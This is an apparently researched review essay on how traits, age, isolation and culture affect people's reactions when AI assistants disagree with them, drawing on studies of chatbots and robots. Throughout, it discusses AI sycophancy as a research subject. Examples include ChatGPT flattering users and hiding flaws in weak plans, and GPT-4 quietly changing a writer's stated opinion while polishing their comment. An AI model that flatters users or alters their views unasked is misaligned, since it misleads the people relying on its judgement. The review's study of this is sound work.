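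A narcissistic founder might react to a correction from an AI by insulting the AI or giving it one star. But the correction would be private and come from a machine, so she would not lose standing in front of a rival. She may mind it less for that reason, or more because she thinks a machine has no right to judge her.

Self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler tested this in *Why People Self-Verify* (1992) by having people read what two evaluators thought of them and then choose which one to interact with. People with negative views of themselves tended to choose the evaluator who thought poorly of them.

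People with low self-esteem don't necessarily want an AI to disagree with them. Suppose a first-time founder writes, "I'm hopeless with numbers, so this plan is probably rubbish." An assistant that calls the plan rubbish is agreeing with her. If the plan is decent apart from one figure, the assistant is being sycophantic, because it supports her view more than the facts justify. An assistant that disagreed would tell her that most of the plan is sound.

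Experiments that treat praise as agreement and criticism as disagreement would misclassify both kinds of reply to a person who thinks poorly of herself. They could record her as tolerant of disagreement when she was looking for confirmation. Her ratings could also depend on what she was asked to rate, since she might find the harsh reply more believable and the kind one more pleasant. To separate these reactions, researchers would have to ask people what they think of themselves before the AI gives its view.

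Agreeableness doesn't clearly predict tolerance for AI disagreement either. Agreeable people like harmony, so they might dislike an argument, but they also tend to give others the benefit of the doubt. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues found that it reliably changed reactions to sycophantic AI.

The table sets out the prediction for each trait beside the best evidence.

| Trait | Predicted reaction to AI disagreement | Best evidence | Does it concern AI disagreement? |
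|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Welcomes sound objections and marks down weak ones | High scorers gained more accuracy from cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues), but the trait did not predict AI use (Yu and colleagues) | No, it concerns AI advice and the choice to use AI |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Revises more readily when given evidence | High scorers revised their ratings of an AI's work less often (Ghosh and colleagues) | No, it concerns questions about the AI's own plan |
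| Intellectual humility | Revises more readily | No detectable effect on opinion change (Hruschka and Appel) | Yes, but only persuasion |
| Receptiveness to opposing views | Gets less angry and judges more fairly | Receptive people judged opposing arguments more fairly (Minson, Chen and Tinsley) | No, it concerns disagreement between people |
| Critical thinking in AI use | Checks an objection before accepting it | High scorers judged a chatbot's claims more accurately (Lau and colleagues) | No, it concerns checking the AI |
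| Confidence in one's competence | Acts on fewer objections | Self-rated experts accepted 38 per cent of contrary advice and others 73 per cent (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*) | Yes, but only uptake |
| Narcissism | Resents criticism | Narcissistic people retaliated more after an insult (Bushman and Baumeister) | No, it concerns insults between people |
| Low self-esteem | Accepts criticism that fits the self-image and doubts praise | People with negative self-views chose an unfavourable evaluator (Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler) | No, it concerns feedback between people |
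| Agreeableness | Unclear | No reliable effect (Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues) | Partly, since some comparisons involved only affirmation |

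## Age and life situation

Older employees seem to take unfavourable feedback from a manager harder than younger ones do, and to care more about how considerately the manager delivers it. Little is known about whether age changes how people react to disagreement from an AI. The evidence on life situation comes mostly from personal accounts, in which some distressed or isolated people explain why they want a chatbot to validate them. They may also be the people who most need it to point out their mistakes.

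### What employees of different ages want from feedback

*Age Differences in Feedback Reactions* (Wang, Burlacu and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 623 employees of a machinery manufacturer in Shanghai two weeks before their annual appraisals and again straight after. Employees rated how favourable the feedback was, how considerately the supervisor delivered it, and its quality (how relevant, specific and detailed it was). The researchers combined employees' ratings of their satisfaction with the feedback, its usefulness and its accuracy into one score.

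That score depended on different features of the feedback for younger and older employees. The table gives estimates for employees one standard deviation below and above the average age of 35, calculated from the published regression coefficients. Each figure is the approximate change in the employee's reaction, in standard deviations, when one feature of the feedback rises by one standard deviation.

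| Feature of the feedback | Employee aged about 28 | Employee aged about 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Considerately delivered | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| High quality | 0.43 | −0.05 |

The younger employee cared almost entirely about whether the feedback was useful, while the older one cared about whether it was favourable and kind.

Wang and colleagues explain this with psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory. Young people tend to see their time as open-ended, so they work on gaining knowledge and skills that will be useful later. As people come to see their time as limited, they care more about feeling good now and getting on well with others. On this theory, an older founder of a meal-box company would mind an unpleasant correction more than a younger one, and would get less satisfaction from learning something.

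The employees had also said beforehand what they used feedback for. Older employees were more inclined to use it to learn how others saw them, and younger ones to improve their work and advance their careers. When the analysis controlled for these purposes, age made almost no difference. A 50-year-old retraining for a new career might therefore react much like the typical 28-year-old.

Only about 6 per cent of the employees were 50 or over, so the study is weak evidence about old age. Criticism from a supervisor is also more threatening than criticism from a chatbot, because it can affect someone's pay or promotion.

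In *Unpleasant Situations Elicit Different Emotional Responses in Younger and Older Adults*, Charles and Carstensen (2008) note that older adults report less distress over conflicts with other people than younger adults do. In *The Role of Age and Motivation for the Experience of Social Acceptance*, Nikitin, Schoch and Freund (2014) compared 55 people aged 18 to 33 with 58 people aged 61 to 85. The younger group reported stronger negative emotions when rejected, but the older group was more motivated to avoid bad social experiences.

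Older people may stay calm partly because they avoid unpleasant exchanges. If so, an older user might give a good rating to an assistant that contradicted them and then stop using it.

### Teenagers and friendly chatbots

Direct evidence about age and AI disagreement is scarce. Cheng and colleagues found no reliable effect of age on reactions to sycophancy, but their test could detect only a large difference. Researchers studying teenagers have looked more at friendliness than at disagreement.

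Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each child. In both, a chatbot talked with a student whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot talked like a friend ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The other used an informational tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. The children liked the friendly chatbot more (4.38 vs. 3.77 out of 5) and trusted it more (3.95 vs. 3.64). Kim and colleagues report that the children found the two similarly helpful, but the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than for trust.

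Neither chatbot told the student they were wrong. The researchers meant the conversations to differ only in style, but the chatbots' judgements also differ slightly. When the student complains that the group doesn't care, the friendly chatbot replies "But I care", which doesn't dispute the complaint. The informational one suggests that groups sometimes overlook valuable ideas unintentionally. The children may therefore have preferred the friendly chatbot partly because it took the student's side.

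Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the informational chatbot. The difference may not be due to age alone, because parents were choosing for their child and the children were choosing for themselves.

### Who reacts to companion-like behaviour

Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, tested how different groups react when a chatbot behaves like a companion, which is a separate question from how they react to disagreement. The behaviours included validating the user's feelings, calling the user "my darling" and claiming to have a sister. A language model wrote the conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. In one study 628 Americans rated them, and in another 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria did.

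On average, people liked the chatbot slightly less, and trusted it slightly less as a source of information, when it behaved like a companion. The drops seemed larger among women, older people and those who seldom used AI. In the American study, women and the older half of participants liked companion-like chatbots significantly less than ordinary ones, while men and the younger half showed no significant change.

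As in the earlier Data Colada example, this doesn't establish that the groups differ. Direct tests in the American study did support a gender difference in liking (p = 0.03) and in how humanlike the chatbot seemed (p = 0.01). For age, Anthis and colleagues describe only one significant interaction in that study, for how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

The researchers also tested "invalidation", in which the chatbot criticised, dismissed or trivialised what the user felt or thought, sometimes by disagreeing. Raters liked and trusted this chatbot less, but the reported group differences concern companionship behaviour. An older woman who dislikes a chatbot calling her "my darling" may still welcome its criticism of her business plan. Invalidation would also be a poor test of tolerance for disagreement, because a dismissive chatbot is rude as well.

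### Age, generation and practice

Even a clear difference between age groups would be hard to interpret. Suppose the fall in a person's rating under disagreement changes by a for each year of age and by c for each later year of birth. In a survey held in 2026, birth year is 2026 minus age, so

fall = a·age + c·(2026 − age) = (a − c)·age + 2026c

The survey can't separate the effect of age from that of generation. If 70-year-olds mind disagreement more than 30-year-olds, they may have become less tolerant with age, or their generation may always have minded more. The same problem affects the Shanghai study, since employees aged 28 and 42 grew up in very different Chinese economies.

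Following the same people for ten years would hold their birth year constant, but chatbots would change over that time. Comparing the 50-year-olds of 2026 with those of 2036 has the same problem. Researchers could reduce it by using the same model both times, although people's expectations of AI would still change.

Familiarity with AI is easier to separate from age, because researchers can give half of a group of older people a month's practice with a chatbot before testing everyone. In Anthis and colleagues' American study, frequent AI users rated every kind of chatbot higher. Adjusting for frequency of use removes this overall difference, but to isolate the effect of age, the analysis must also account for whether frequent users react differently to the behaviour being tested. Older users may also know more about the subject, which would make them more likely to be right when they reject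 a correction.

### Reasons for wanting validation

In Kim and colleagues' study, children who preferred the friendly chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the informational one or liked both. Adults in difficult situations have described why an affirming chatbot appeals to them.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users disliked ChatGPT's flattery and had found ways to detect it. They gave it deliberately weak business ideas, asked the same question from different angles, or compared its answers with those of other chatbots. Some then told it to challenge them, some learned to skip the compliments, and others switched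 to another AI.

Other users defended its agreeableness, including people processing trauma or difficult relationships, people with low self-esteem, and people without supportive friends or family. Some wrote that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and some said it had saved their lives.

But distress did not always make people want agreement. A user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave illness statistics without question, which made the anxiety worse. Another had been sure a project would succeed, then realised that the chatbot's praise meant nothing and gave the project up.

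Posts like these can show why people want validation but not how many do. Noshin and colleagues estimate from word lists that about 10 per cent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and related behaviour and 9 per cent was negative. But their search terms included words as general as "letter" and "conversation", so these figures are very rough. Some of the descriptions of vulnerable users also came from other people on the forum, who were guessing what a lonely person would want.

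In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. In written answers, participants with supportive friends or family often preferred to ask them. Others turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else, could not afford a therapist or feared being judged. One lesbian participant in a rural, religious area expected a chatbot to be less biased than the people around her.

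This kind of validation isn't necessarily sycophantic. If everyone around a young man tells him that being gay is shameful, an assistant that tells him it isn't is judging fairly. If he has come to believe them, the assistant may even be disagreeing with him.

Participants also disagreed about chatbots' general agreeableness. Some valued the empathy, while others called chatbots "too pro-me" or a "yes man". Two participants criticised the pandering but also valued a chatbot as an affirming place to vent. They may have wanted different things at different times, such as sympathy after a bad day and candour before a decision.

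Being LGBTQ+ is a poor stand-in for being isolated. Across 15 scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues estimate that LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely.

### Nobody else to notice the mistake

Someone with a sympathetic partner already gets reassurance at home, so a chatbot's reassurance adds less. But partners and friends also notice mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each friend who hears a bad plan has a 30 per cent chance of talking the person out of it. A candid assistant has a 60 per cent chance of doing so and a sycophantic one a 10 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that the plan survives n friends and an assistant that succeeds with probability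 q is

(1 − q) × 0.7ⁿ

| | Candid assistant | Sycophantic assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three friends | 14% | 31% | 17 points |
| No friends | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

Replacing the candid assistant with the sycophantic one does about three times as much damage to the person with no friends as to the person with friends. The true gap may be smaller, because real friends flatter too and often share the same blind spots. An agreeable chatbot might also reduce the number of friends a person has. One Reddit user described people who drift away from friends who are trying to help, because ChatGPT keeps telling them that those friends are the problem.

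These accounts seem to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that weaker social ties did not detectably strengthen the effects of sycophantic AI. One explanation is that the experimenters assigned people to an AI, whereas in ordinary life people choose whether to ask one. Isolation could make people seek validation more often without making each conversation affect them more. Someone who discusses personal problems with a chatbot four times a week receives about 17 times as much validation as someone who does so once a month, even if both react the same way. The experiments could also have missed a moderate difference, especially if few participants were in acute distress.

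It is also possible that isolated people are right about why they want validation, but that many other people want it too. More than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic AI, and the researchers had not selected them for loneliness or distress. To find out whether distress changes what a person wants, researchers could measure the person's distress before each of several conversations and let them choose between a validating and a challenging assistant each time.

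## How cultures differ over open disagreement

Countries differ in how openly people contradict one another, and especially in who may contradict whom. But people who phrase criticism indirectly may still want to know about their mistakes. In some experiments, students in East Asia worked harder after failing than after succeeding. People within a country also differ so much that nationality is a poor guide to how any one person will take a correction.

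### Politeness and face

Suppose the founder of the meal-box company presents her two-year figure at a meeting, and three people notice that it is wrong: a trainee, her co-founder and the company's main investor. Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in *Politeness* (1987), treats open disagreement as a threat to the listener's face. The weight of the threat is

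W = D + P + R

A disagreement carries more weight the greater the social distance between speaker and listener, the more power the listener has over the speaker, and the more serious an imposition the culture considers this kind of remark. As that weight rises, speakers move from plain statements to softened ones, then to hints, and finally to silence. The listener has a lot of power over the trainee, who might only ask whether the trial figures are final. The co-founder can speak fairly plainly, and the investor more plainly still.

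Researchers often test such predictions by describing a situation and asking people to write what they would say, which may differ from what they would actually say in person. Yoshiko Matsumoto raised a deeper objection in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988). Brown and Levinson treat freedom from imposition as a basic part of face everywhere, but in Japan, showing that one knows one's place in a relationship can matter more.

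Face negotiation theory, developed by the communication researcher Stella Ting-Toomey, predicts that in a conflict, people in individualist cultures mostly protect their own face and argue their case, while people in collectivist cultures pay more attention to the other person's face and tend to avoid confrontation. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey (2003) asked 768 people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States about a conflict they remembered. Concern for one's own face was associated with a dominating style, and concern for the other person's face was associated with avoidance and cooperation.

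However, people may remember their own conduct too kindly. The categories of conflict style also come from Western management research, which tends to treat avoidance as a lack of concern for the other person, whereas in Japan or China, staying silent in a meeting could be considerate.

### Directness, rank and the group

The anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished low-context communication, which puts most of the message into words, from high-context communication, which leaves much of it to the situation and shared knowledge. In a low-context setting, all three colleagues would tell the founder that the figure is wrong, while in a high-context setting a pause or a change of subject might be enough. Researchers now use questionnaires to measure directness, but Hall provided no scale for ranking countries. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011) found that many later studies relied on rankings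 with little evidence behind them.

Power distance, or how far people accept and expect unequal authority, has a more precise measure. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), the social psychologist Geert Hofstede calculated it from surveys of IBM employees:

index = 135 − 25a + b − c

Here a is the average answer to a question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom), b is the percentage who see their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and c is the percentage who would prefer a manager who consults them. In two invented examples, a country with values of 2.5, 60 per cent and 40 per cent scores 92.5, and a country with values of 3.5, 30 per cent and 60 per cent scores 17.5.

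On Hofstede's power distance index, India scores 77 and the United States 40, which implies that an Indian trainee would be less likely to speak up than an American one. But the index already includes fear of disagreeing, so using it to explain why juniors keep quiet is partly circular. Brendan McSweeney (2002) also objected that employees of a single company cannot represent a nation.

Individualism and collectivism describe how far people put their own goals before their group's. Hofstede measured them by asking employees how much they valued things such as personal time and freedom at work. Other researchers ask people whether they see themselves as independent or as part of their relationships. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which people from collectivist cultures disagreed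 more politely and indirectly, and were more willing to look for a middle ground.

Average answers to these questionnaires can be hard to compare across cultures because people judge themselves against those around them, a problem known as the reference-group effect (Heine, *Culture and Motivation*). A blunt manager in Tokyo and a tactful one in Amsterdam might both call themselves "fairly direct".

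The table shows what each account predicts for the meeting.

| Account | Trainee | Co-founder | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness theory | Hints or asks a question | Softens the point a little | States it plainly |
| Face negotiation, collectivist setting | Avoids the subject or gives way | Looks for a compromise in private | Can criticise, but should let the founder save face |
| Indirect communication | Hints | Hints | Hints |
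| High power distance | Says nothing | Speaks more freely than the trainee | Contradicts her openly |
| Collectivism | Puts the group's harmony first | Looks for a middle ground | Corrects her without dividing the group |

### Hierarchical and blunt

Russia appears to combine strong hierarchy with blunt criticism, so it does not fit a simple division between a direct, egalitarian West and an indirect, hierarchical East. Hofstede later put its power distance at 93, well above India's score and Japan's 54. In *The Culture Map* (2014), Erin Meyer, who teaches international management, places it among the countries where people criticise bluntly. She finds a different mismatch in the United States, where people generally communicate explicitly but tend to wrap criticism in praise. Meyer's rankings draw heavily on interviews and her work with managers, so they are informed impressions more than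 measurements.

In a hierarchical country, people may be blunt mostly with those below them. A Russian founder could be used to hearing "this is wrong" from an investor and still resent it from a trainee.

Japanese speakers have a reputation for indirectness, but how directly they disagree can also depend on the other person's status. Beebe and Takahashi (1989) compared how Americans and Japanese speakers of English disagreed with and criticised people of higher and lower status. The Japanese speakers adjusted more to the other person's status, and they were not always the more indirect group.

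### Indirect people can still want correction

People who care about face have a reason to want their mistakes found. As Heine points out, face is easy to lose and hard to gain, so a cautious person will look for weaknesses and correct them before anyone else notices. She might hate being contradicted at a meeting but be grateful for a private note beforehand.

*Divergent Consequences of Success and Failure in Japan and North America* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2001) tested how people respond to failure. In one experiment, American and Japanese students took what they thought was a creativity test. Each item gave three words, such as "sleep", "fantasy" and "day", and asked for a word that linked them (here, "dream"). Some students received an easy version and others a very hard one. They marked their own answers in private and compared their scores with invented results for other students,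 which made them believe they had done very well or very badly.

A computer then appeared to crash before the next part of the study. While the experimenter went for help, the students could do more word puzzles or a different task, tracing a figure without lifting the pencil. The experimenter secretly timed them.

The Japanese students spent longer on the word puzzles after failing than after succeeding. The test statistics in *Self-Improving Motivations and Collectivism* (Heine and Raineri, 2009) imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.002). The Americans spent about 0.4 standard deviations longer after succeeding, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.10). A similar experiment provides firmer evidence for North Americans, as its Canadian participants persisted significantly longer after success than after failure.

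Heine and Raineri repeated the procedure with 60 students in Chile, which ranked 33rd of 40 countries on Hofstede's individualism scale. Shu and Lam's *Is it Always Good to Provide Positive Feedback to Students* used a different task, in which 109 students in Hong Kong searched a grid for a sequence of symbols. The researchers told students they had done better than 70 per cent of their peers or worse than 60 per cent, then let them search a second grid for as long as they liked.

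| Students and follow-up task | Average time after success | Average time after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chileans, more word puzzles | 129 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Chileans, figure tracing | 539 seconds | 246 seconds |
| Hong Kong Chinese, second grid | 739 seconds | 772 seconds |
| North Americans in Hong Kong, second grid | 782 seconds | 646 seconds |

The Hong Kong results partly replicate the original pattern. The North Americans gave up sooner after failure than after success, while the Chinese students persisted about equally long after both. Performance matched the original pattern more closely. The Chinese students found more sequences after failure than after success (41.2 against 37.7), and the North Americans found fewer (38.5 against 41.8). The groups differed in other ways too, as the North Americans had typically been in Hong Kong for only a few months and took part for money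 instead of course credit.

Heine and Raineri see a self-improving tendency in the Chileans, who were more willing to move on to something new after a success. That interpretation is doubtful, because failure may simply have discouraged the others. Chileans who had failed spent no longer on the puzzles they were bad at, and they spent a total of 380 seconds on both tasks, compared with 668 for those who had succeeded.

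The Japanese result is still good evidence that people from a culture known for indirectness can work hard to correct a weakness. But the experiment measured effort after a private test score, and a student who works harder after a bad score may still have hated receiving it. The result is therefore closer to a measure of whether people act on an AI's disagreement than of how they rate it.

Heine reports an experiment by Kanagawa, Cross and Markus in which Japanese students described themselves more critically in front of others, especially a professor, than when alone, while Americans' descriptions hardly changed. Researchers studying how people respond to criticism should therefore record who else is present.

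### Indians and Americans writing to strangers

Shahid and colleagues studied how people express disagreement constructively online and what happens when an AI helps them. First, 103 people in India and the United States read Reddit threads about homophobia or Islamophobia, then chose between pairs of replies written by GPT-4. Both replies in a pair took the same side, but one argued for it step by step, while the other weighed different viewpoints and looked for a middle ground.

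Americans judged the middle-ground reply more constructive in 73 per cent of pairs and Indians in 65 per cent, although theories of individualism predict that Americans will prefer the step-by-step argument. With about 50 people from each country, the difference between the two countries could be due to chance.

The researchers then asked another 103 people to write replies of their own, and about half of them had help from GPT-4 after a first draft. The researchers found no significant difference between Indian and American comments in the linguistic features they associate with constructiveness, such as politeness, length and words that signal reasoning. Writers from both countries also asked the AI for similar things. Indians asked for a polite and respectful tone in 23 per cent of their requests, and Americans in 24 per cent.

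Readers judged the AI-assisted comment more constructive than an unassisted one in 64 per cent of comparisons, choosing it about 1.8 times as often as the other. Shahid and colleagues describe this as 3.19 times more likely, but they counted each comparison twice, once for the comment readers chose and once for the one they rejected.

The table compares first drafts with the final versions of comments that used the AI's suggestions.

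| Measure | First draft | Final comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 49 words | 73 words |
| Positive sentiment | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Toxicity | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Politeness | 9.86 | 12.44 |
| SMOG index | 5.85 | 14.79 |

Shahid and colleagues treat the higher SMOG score as an improvement in readability. But SMOG estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text, so a higher score means a harder text.

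The AI also changed the writer's opinion in 12 cases, or about 13 per cent. One Indian participant, who wanted to protect the rights of gay people but opposed same-sex marriage, asked the AI to express this better, and it wrote in favour of same-sex marriage. Another participant, who had called Muslims "hardcore", also asked for better delivery, and the AI changed the description to "deep-seated religious commitment".

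Indians and Americans may have written alike because the setting was unlikely to bring out the differences these theories predict. Power distance mainly concerns what juniors and seniors can say to each other, and these participants were answering strangers whose rank they did not know. They were also English-speaking crowd workers, who may resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots. Finally, they were disagreeing with other people in writing, which is weak evidence of how they would react if an AI disagreed with them.

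Earlier findings on online conflict do not follow a simple cultural pattern either. Shahid and colleagues mention research in which Taiwanese people reacted more aggressively than Dutch people when provoked online, apparently to save face.

### Why a country average is a poor guide to one person

Suppose researchers measure how directly people like to receive criticism, and the average in country A is 0.4 standard deviations higher than in country B. Preferences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both countries. If we pick one person from each, the difference between them has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2. The probability that the person from A prefers more directness is

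Φ(0.4/√2) = Φ(0.283) ≈ 0.61

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Someone who always bet on the person from the "more direct" country would win about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

About 34 per cent of people in B prefer more directness than the average person in A. If the midpoint between the two averages separates people who want blunt corrections from those who want gentle ones, an assistant that gave blunt corrections to everyone in A and gentle ones to everyone in B would misjudge 42 per cent of them. With equal numbers from each country, nationality explains about 4 per cent of the variance in preferences, and differences between people in the same country account for the rest.

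Larger differences between cultures also leave plenty of overlap. After failure, the Chinese students in Shu and Lam's study persisted 126 seconds longer on average than the North Americans. Given the two groups' standard deviations, and assuming roughly normal distributions, a random North American student would still outlast a random Chinese student about 28 per cent of the time.

A company choosing default settings for a million users could still reasonably start from the average preference in each country, if it had measured those preferences well. But once a user has said "just tell me what's wrong", that request is far better evidence of what she wants than her nationality.

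### Subordinate, peer, expert or tool

Most of these accounts predict what people will tolerate from someone whose rank they know, but an AI assistant has no obvious rank. It takes orders and drafts letters, so it looks like a subordinate, and in a country with high power distance a subordinate is not supposed to tell a founder that her figure is wrong. If she thinks of the assistant as a peer, she might accept the correction in private but expect some tact.

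A user could also treat the assistant as an expert. An auditor can contradict a chief executive because finding mistakes is the auditor's job, and people who respect authority may defer to such a judgement more readily than others. Or the user might see the assistant as a tool. Few people lose face when a spreadsheet displays an error message, although a tool that comments on their judgement may seem to go beyond its purpose.

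The same cultural trait could raise or lower tolerance, depending on whether people see the AI as a subordinate or an expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a country with high power distance rate an AI 1.5 points lower for disagreeing if they see it as a subordinate, but only 0.3 points lower if they see it as an expert. In a country with low power distance, the drops are 0.8 points for a subordinate and 0.6 for an expert. If four fifths of users in both countries see a subordinate and the rest see an expert, the average drop is 1.26 points in the high power distance country and 0.76 in the other, so the first looks less tolerant. If four fifths see an expert instead, the averages are 0.54 and 0.64, and the first looks more tolerant.

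None of the theories predicts which role people will give a machine, or whether that role will stay the same. The founder might treat the assistant as a tool when it formats her plan, as an expert when it explains a tax rule, and as an impertinent junior when it questions her retention figure.

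## Cross-cultural tests with chatbots and robots

Experiments in several countries suggest that people respond better to a machine whose way of speaking suits their culture. These experiments are much weaker evidence on whether AI disagreement bothers people more in one country than another, because researchers mostly varied how the machine talked, not whether it agreed. Many samples were also small, and ratings from different countries are hard to compare.

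### Robots that hinted and robots that told

The first experiments used robots. In *Effects of Communication Style and Culture on Ability to Accept Recommendations from Robots* (2009), Rau, Li and Li had a robot give Chinese and German participants explicit or implicit recommendations. An explicit robot tells people which option to choose, while an implicit one might only mention that an option has advantages. The Chinese participants liked and trusted the robot more than the Germans did, and were more likely to accept its implicit recommendations.

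*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies of culture and robots, lists the study's sample as 16 Chinese and 16 German participants and its robot as built from Lego parts. With groups this small, a difference must be about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so the size of the reported effects is very uncertain.

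Wang, Rau and colleagues (2009) ran a related experiment in China, *Responsiveness to robots*, and also varied whether the robot belonged to the participant's own group. Chinese participants again responded more to implicit robots. *When in Rome* (2010), by the same researchers, used a much larger sample of 80 Chinese and 80 American teams, each with two people, and measured how far people changed their decisions after a robot teammate made recommendations. This is close to measuring how much people act on AI disagreement, since a recommendation can change a decision only if it differs from what the person had in mind.

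Implicit communication helped the robot more with Chinese participants than with Americans. But the Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots and relied less on the robot's advice. These results can both be true, because a hint might influence a Chinese team more than an instruction would, but still less than it would influence an American team.

The results also depend on which Western group is used for comparison. Chinese participants were more favourable to robots than Germans in one experiment and less favourable than Americans in another. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes a further study in which Chinese and Korean participants found robots more likeable and trustworthy than Germans did, while Germans preferred to use robots as tools.

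Later work has weakened the cultural explanation. Lim and colleagues warn that low statistical power and inconsistent methods make the field's findings hard to generalise. They also describe research in which experience mattered more than nationality. In a comparison of 47 French and 22 Japanese people, the French felt safer around robots and warmer towards them, but how long people had been exposed to robots explained the difference. In a survey of 467 people from seven countries, owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo had more positive attitudes than non-owners, whatever their nationality. Americans were the most positive national group, despite Japan's reputation for loving robots.

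In *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, Sanoubari and Young had Indian and American crowd workers watch a video of three humanoid robots interacting and judge whether the robots suited various tasks. They report that culture was associated with preferred communication style for one task, caring for older adults. If the preference for hints were a stable feature of a culture, it would probably appear in more of the tasks.

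The robot experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Their participants were mostly meeting an unfamiliar machine, whereas people who ask a chatbot for advice every day have learned what to expect from it. The experiments also varied only the robot's delivery. None of the Chinese, German or American participants met a robot that agreed with everything, so the results can't show who would have preferred one.

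### A debating partner for Americans and Latin Americans

In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails for Latin American participants*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua hold open conversations with Llama, a Meta language model. Participants discussed issues such as abortion, the death penalty and genetically modified food in their native language for 10 to 15 rounds.

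Some participants talked to a deliberative chatbot, which set out the arguments that different groups in a country make for and against a position on an issue. The chatbot represented either the participant's own country or another one. The control chatbot stubbornly defended one side of the issue without any cultural background. Participants rated replies with emojis during the conversation and attached tags such as "respectful" or "culturally unknowledgeable". They also answered questions about intercultural empathy before and after the conversation.

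The deliberative chatbot was associated with more empathy among Americans, but only indirectly. They felt more positive emotion with it than with the stubborn one, and those who felt more positive emotion had more empathy afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the emotions, so this last link might exist because people who already had more empathy enjoyed the conversation more.

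The evidence that the two groups differ is also mixed. The indirect effect through emotion was 0.038 for Americans (95% interval 0.003 to 0.073) and 0.013 for Latin Americans (−0.010 to 0.036). Only the American effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.025 with a standard error of about 0.022, which is no evidence that the groups differ. The indirect effect through satisfaction with the chatbot differs more, at 0.053 for Americans and −0.001 for Latin Americans. The published standard error for the Latin American figure, 0.001, looks like a misprint. If it should be about 0.010, the difference has a p-value of about 0.02.

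Latin Americans were more likely to tag the chatbot as disrespectful, whichever version they used (b = 0.95, p = 0.043). If that coefficient is in log-odds, their odds of using the tag were about 2.6 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from barely above 1 to about 6.5. Participants had eight tags to choose from, so one result this close to the significance threshold could be due to chance.

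Latin Americans tagged the chatbot as disrespectful more often than Americans did in every condition. This is a difference in how they judged the chatbot overall (b2 in the earlier model), not in how they reacted to being opposed (b3), so the results don't show that Latin Americans are less tolerant of disagreement from a machine. Americans tagged the stubborn chatbot as disrespectful more often than the deliberative one. The stubborn chatbot was the most likely to contradict people, but it would have agreed with anyone who shared its opinion. The researchers asked participants for their views beforehand, so a further analysis could compare people it contradicted with people it supported.

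Language is harder to rule out. Latin Americans talked to Llama in Spanish or Portuguese, and Villanueva and colleagues note that only about 5 per cent of its training data is in languages other than English. The chatbot may have given them worse answers. Since no Latin American used English and no American used Spanish, the experiment cannot separate the effects of language and culture. Randomly assigning bilingual Mexicans to one language or the other would help.

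The researchers favour poor cultural fit as the explanation, meaning that the chatbot knew too little about the participants' countries. A Brazilian complained that a reply read like a school-leaving exam essay, and a Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to foreign markets. These comments suggest that the answers lacked depth, although an American could easily have made the Colombian's complaint. They don't explain why anyone would call the chatbot disrespectful, unless a shallow answer about someone's own country feels like an insult. Poor cultural fit and poor Spanish or Portuguese are both more plausible explanations than an aversion to disagreement.

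### The same friendliness in Brazil and Japan

Making a chatbot friendlier is an obvious way to soften its corrections, but people in different countries may prefer different kinds of friendliness. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally*. They did not vary how much the chatbot disagreed with participants, who chatted with it for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food, where there was little to correct.

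In the first of two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o in their own languages and rated how humanlike it seemed, from 1 to 5. The countries fell into two clusters:

| Cluster | Countries | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Brazil | 3.98 |
| Lower | United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea | 3.29 |

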